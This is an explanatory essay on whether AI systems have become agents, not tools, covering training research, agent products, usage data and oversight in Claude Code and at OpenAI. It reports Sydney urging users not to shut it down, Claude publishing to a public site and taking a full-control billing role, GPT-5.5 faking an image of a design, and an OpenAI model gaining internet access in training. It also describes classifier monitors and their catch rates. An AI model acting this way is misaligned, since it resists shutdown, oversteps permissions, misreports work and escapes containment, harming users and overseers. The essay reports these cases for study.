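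Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when allowed very many. This suggests that the training mostly made good solutions more likely and narrowed the range of solutions the models tried. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They found problems that the trained model could solve but its base model could not, however many attempts the base model got.

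The two findings are compatible if short training mainly sharpens existing skills and longer training adds some. The difference may matter little to a user who wants one correct answer. It matters more for Gwern's claim that exploration can find what imitation can't, as it did in Go. Longer training also brings diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) reports "log-linear" improvement in its model MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of steps, which means that each equal gain takes a multiple of the previous amount of training.

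These models learn by writing text and being graded on it. A model trained this way can still be a tool that answers a question and stops. Reinforcement learning therefore supports Gwern's claim about how to train a clever system much better than it supports his claim that the system must act in the world.

### Tools and tests

Scores with and without tools are more direct evidence about external action. In November 2025, Moonshot, another Chinese company, tested its model Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model scored 23.9 percent on its own and 44.9 percent when it could search the web and run code. Some of that gain comes from access to facts, which a tool AI could get from a person with a search engine. But Moonshot said the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, and few people would want to approve them one at a time.

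Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models reason at length, and giving them more computation per answer. One measure, based on a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Since several things changed within a few months, the results can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

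Medical diagnosis resembles the threshold example, because a doctor chooses each question based on the last answer. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study, published in *Science*, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. It also reports that on more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

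That compares a machine with people, but testing Gwern's claim requires comparing a machine that chooses its tests well with one that doesn't. Microsoft's first paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (June 2025), came closer to that comparison. MAI-DxO, which organizes a language model into a panel of cooperating roles, reached about 80 percent accuracy with OpenAI's model o3. It spent 70 percent less on tests than o3 did without the panel, at similar accuracy, so choosing tests better reduced spending more than it improved diagnosis. A tool AI could achieve the same result, because a physician could order every test the system recommends.

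### The record of pretraining

Barak's side of the argument gained new evidence in November 2026, when OpenAI published how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The measure is *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next piece of text. GPT-4's figure of about 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent for the correct piece, and a figure of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

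*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a view much like Barak's. He writes that modern AI's many other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Training after pretraining can make a model more capable with little change in its loss, which measures the error in its predictions of text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,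 2026) compares two models with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

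Pretraining then began to improve quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a two-part line to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out an internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain. Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning has made the other unnecessary. Reinforcement learning produced large gains while pretraining barely improved, but it started from models that had already learned an enormous amount by prediction.

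The jump might be an example of Gwern's fourth level, if AI agents designed the better training methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks a more ordinary explanation should be considered first. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Pachocki thinks a comparable burst of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, this time with AI contributing to the discoveries.

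## How the prediction has fared with language models

By early 2023 Gwern's prediction seemed doubtful. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, could pass law exams, write programs and discuss almost any subject. Most people just typed a question and read the answer. The model had gained its abilities mainly by predicting text, which broadly fit Barak's forklift argument, and its users took nearly every action themselves.

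### The retrospective of April 2023

Ben West, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone could now judge who had been right about tool and agent AIs. His post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023), presented Karnofsky's claim that people should picture AGI as a tool by default, Yudkowsky's doubts, and Gwern's prediction that agents would win.

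JP Addison, who worked on the forum's software, answered that "both were fairly wrong". Karnofsky's camp had not foreseen single systems useful for so many things, and their opponents had not foreseen that such systems would be "extremely non-agentic". Addison would have expected that much general ability to require agency. After rereading the 2012 post, Addison leaned slightly toward Karnofsky, who had argued only that AI need not be an agent. Addison still thought agents would probably come.

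Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the description "extremely non-agentic". He pointed out that language models predict people, and people pursue goals. Many users had talked with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing, while it tried to persuade them not to shut it down. Addison replied that language models' agency should be compared with what one would expect of an AI that can pass the law-school admission test. Testers had needed to coax GPT-4 into even rudimentary independent action.

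Another commenter, RobertM, called the distinction between tools and agents "basically confused", arguing that an answer is useful when it helps the reader bring about a particular result. If a system plans better than people do, its plans must have a goal, and on this view it hardly matters whether the system or the reader carries them out. This argument is about danger, and it leaves out the one advantage Armstrong had granted to tools, that users can stop partway through a plan. Gwern's forecast is still meaningful, because anyone can observe whether a person approves each step an AI takes.

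Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought AI was already on course for agents. He was also the only one to say what would change his mind. He would count himself "very wrong and very surprised" if, five years later, four things were all true:

- The most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete.
- They could not take a long series of actions, reacting to each result, without a person in the loop.
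- They could not learn while in use.
- Nobody had coordinated to slow the development of agents.

His deadline is April 2028, but the first two predictions have already turned out false. Current systems start from text prediction, but their developers then train them extensively to complete tasks, and the systems can take hundreds of actions in a row. The fourth prediction does describe most of the period, since companies raced to build agents and did not seriously discuss slowing down until 2026.

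Learning while in use is the part of Gwern's forecast that has come true least. The leading commercial models do not normally change their weights as people use them. They can keep notes in files and read them later, and developers can train the next version on records of past sessions. The notes might generously be called a form of learning, but Gwern's argument doesn't depend on whether they count, because a model that learns from experience between versions still benefits from having acted.

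### Acting when asked and having aims

Gwern had given his view of language models in late 2021, in the same LessWrong comment as his remarks on drones. He wrote that agency increasingly looked like "the default, and difficult to keep from leaking into any system" of interesting ability. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the capacity to run any possible program. Programmers often build a simple system, such as a set of formatting rules, and later discover that it has this capacity. He thought agency would likewise appear without anyone engineering it.

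Two years later he defended that view in the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, a LessWrong post. The post endorsed his essay and argued that AIs are also pushed toward agency because setting their own subgoals lets them break a hard problem into manageable parts. A commenter who had almost accepted the original argument wrote that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency" and that no alignment theorist had predicted this gap between intelligence and agency.

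Gwern argued that language models showed an enormous amount of agency because they had learned to imitate the people who wrote their training text. Such models write plans without being asked to, and researchers had used them, without extra training, to control robots. Companies had also quickly connected them to the internet and other software, which he took as confirmation of his essay.

The commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that a language model will use tools if someone supplies them, but has no discernible drive to change the world to its liking and becomes inactive again after responding. By this point, Gwern was discussing the ability to act when asked, while the commenter was discussing whether a model has aims of its own. The economic argument requires only the ability to act, since a customer who wants a program fixed has no use for a model with its own aims.

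Agents have since shown behavior that fits neither description well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automatic check stopped inside the company. In one, Anthropic's model Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. In both cases Claude was pursuing the user's task, but by means the user would have refused. An agent with enough freedom in how it carries out a task can therefore cause harm without having any aim of its own.

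The record on the 2021 remark is mixed. Habryka's example of Sydney and Gwern's examples of robots suggest that some agency does come with text prediction. But when testers coaxed GPT-4 in 2023, it could describe a plan far better than it could follow one. Dependable agents arrived only after developers trained models for that purpose and built software around them.

### From plugins to working agents

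The products appeared in roughly this order:

- **June 2020.** By Gwern's account, programmers needed only a few weeks with GPT-3 before one of them connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.
- **March 2023.** OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services. A free program called AutoGPT had GPT-4 write itself a list of tasks and work through them in a loop.
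- **December 2024 to February 2025.** Google showed Project Mariner, a prototype that operates a web browser. OpenAI released Operator, which does the same, and deep research, which searches and reads for many minutes before writing a report. Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs on the user's computer.
- **May 2025.** Microsoft built its developer conference around the "age of AI agents". Google announced a method by which a user shows an agent a task once and the agent learns to plan similar ones.
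- **2026.** OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Astra* as the best model yet at using computers, browsing the web and engineering software.

AutoGPT is almost exactly the trivial outer loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. As Tallinn expected, somebody added it as soon as a suitable predictor existed. But AutoGPT tended to lose track of its task, and its early failures encouraged people who doubted that language models would become agents. The loop was easy to write, but it was hard to make a model reliable enough to repeat it many times without a mistake ruining the work.

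Companies built agents mainly for the reason Gwern gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, says agents make business sense because users want them and investors are excited about them. The site accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that AI will become agent-like. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also made the commercial case in January 2025, when he wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year.

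### How much people use agents

Agents now account for a large share of AI computing. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) analyzed about two quadrillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. About 1.1 quadrillion, or 55 percent, came from agents. The data cover roughly 2 percent of the world's AI use, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more technical than most. Token counts also exaggerate the number of jobs that agents do, because an agent may reread the same files dozens of times in one task, while a person asking for a recipe uses a few hundred tokens. A count of users or conversations would probably show a much larger share for advice.

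Tsyvinski also used 34.8 million US job postings to look for effects on hiring. He measured each public company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, a company's job postings grew 2.11 percent less over the following six months and 3.20 percent less over nine months. The difference was concentrated in postings below senior level. After Tsyvinski controlled for exposure to agents, exposure to AI use in general did not significantly predict job postings. This pattern would be expected if advice helps workers and agents replace some of them, but share prices are an indirect measure, and the companies most exposed to agents may have had other reasons to hire less.

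Agents have spread furthest in programming. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the product. It also reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Adoption elsewhere was slower. The Decoder covered an earlier Anthropic study under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Software suits agents unusually well because tests expose many mistakes automatically and programmers can restore an earlier version of a file. By the reasoning about when a check is worthwhile, agents should spread first where errors are easy to find and undo.

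### How much work agents can finish

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole jobs. The nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

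| Date | Best agent reported | Projects done to standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 percent, so the best score is weak evidence of how the typical agent performs.

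Better models explain only part of the rise. *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), reports that the July test added a second agent, which inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the others. Still, a system that does four in ten such jobs alone is very different from the autocomplete in Kokotajlo's first condition.

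The center also tried to replace its human judges with AI, but the automated judges overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. For work like this, people doing the final check still find problems that AI judges miss. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of a 3D design, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its geometry.

A model that finishes a job to a client's satisfaction may still fall short of a good employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its staff. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. An employer with those results would have good reason to keep a person in charge of the research. Neither test includes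 people and AI working together, so neither can show that removing the person improves the result.

### How much freedom users grant

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports the main findings of Anthropic's February 2026 study of what users let Claude Code do. Among the very longest runs, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The typical run still lasted about 45 seconds, so the change was confined to a small minority of uses.

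Users also gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had largely stopped approving each action in advance and instead watched for trouble, which is close to what Drexler called monitoring.

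This looks like Karnofsky's plan of dropping review step by step as trust grows, but trust may not fully explain it. Anthropic cautions, in text that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just have needed time to change the setting. People who dislike handing over control may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would raise the average among those who stayed.

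Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It partly cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is hard to compare with a 45-minute run, because a model may do five hours of human work in much less time. The steady increase in run length between model releases is better evidence, because it means people were giving unchanged models more freedom.

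In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so that Claude Code no longer asks the user to approve each action. Instead, a separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. By the time of the change, users were approving 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

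To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6 percent of them and the classifier caught 89 percent. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Such low catch rates greatly weaken the case for routine approval. In the earlier example, a check costs $5 and the work goes wrong one time in ten. A reviewer who catches half of all errors is worth paying if an error costs at least $100. That threshold rises to about $370 for a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, and to $1,000 for one who catches 5 percent.

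Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they knew that the code was not their own. Real sessions showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those under the classifier. The users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

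Gwern expected reviewers to become careless and competition to remove them, and both happened here. But the company replaced the reviewer with another check, which was better by the company's own measurements. In the five steps, Gwern treats the choice as one between a human in the loop and no human, and says little about what might replace the human.

### Restrictions that remain

People still make the few important decisions themselves, while delegating the ones that come by the hundred. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, though many of those rejections are probably about taste. Claude Code asks for permission again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and at first it left the new mode optional for large organizations.

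OpenAI has gone further in restricting models during training. It paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning in early October with live access barred (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The models now browse a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

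This is a real restriction, and OpenAI accepted a delay to impose it, but the models are still agents. They choose actions and learn from the results, as AlphaGo did in self-play. Once released, they can act on the live internet for customers.

Whether such limits prevent the move toward agents or only slow it depends on how much speed or capability a company gives up by keeping them. Approving every action takes a person's time at each step, which is the drawback Gwern's argument relies on, and Anthropic kept that default for about a year and a half. A sandbox lets the model work at full speed inside it, so competition gives a company much less reason to remove it, unless training on the live internet produces much better models. In that case, a rival that allowed such training would pull ahead, and OpenAI would have to choose between its rule and its competitive position. At the start of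 December 2026, the rule was about two months old and OpenAI had not yet faced that choice.
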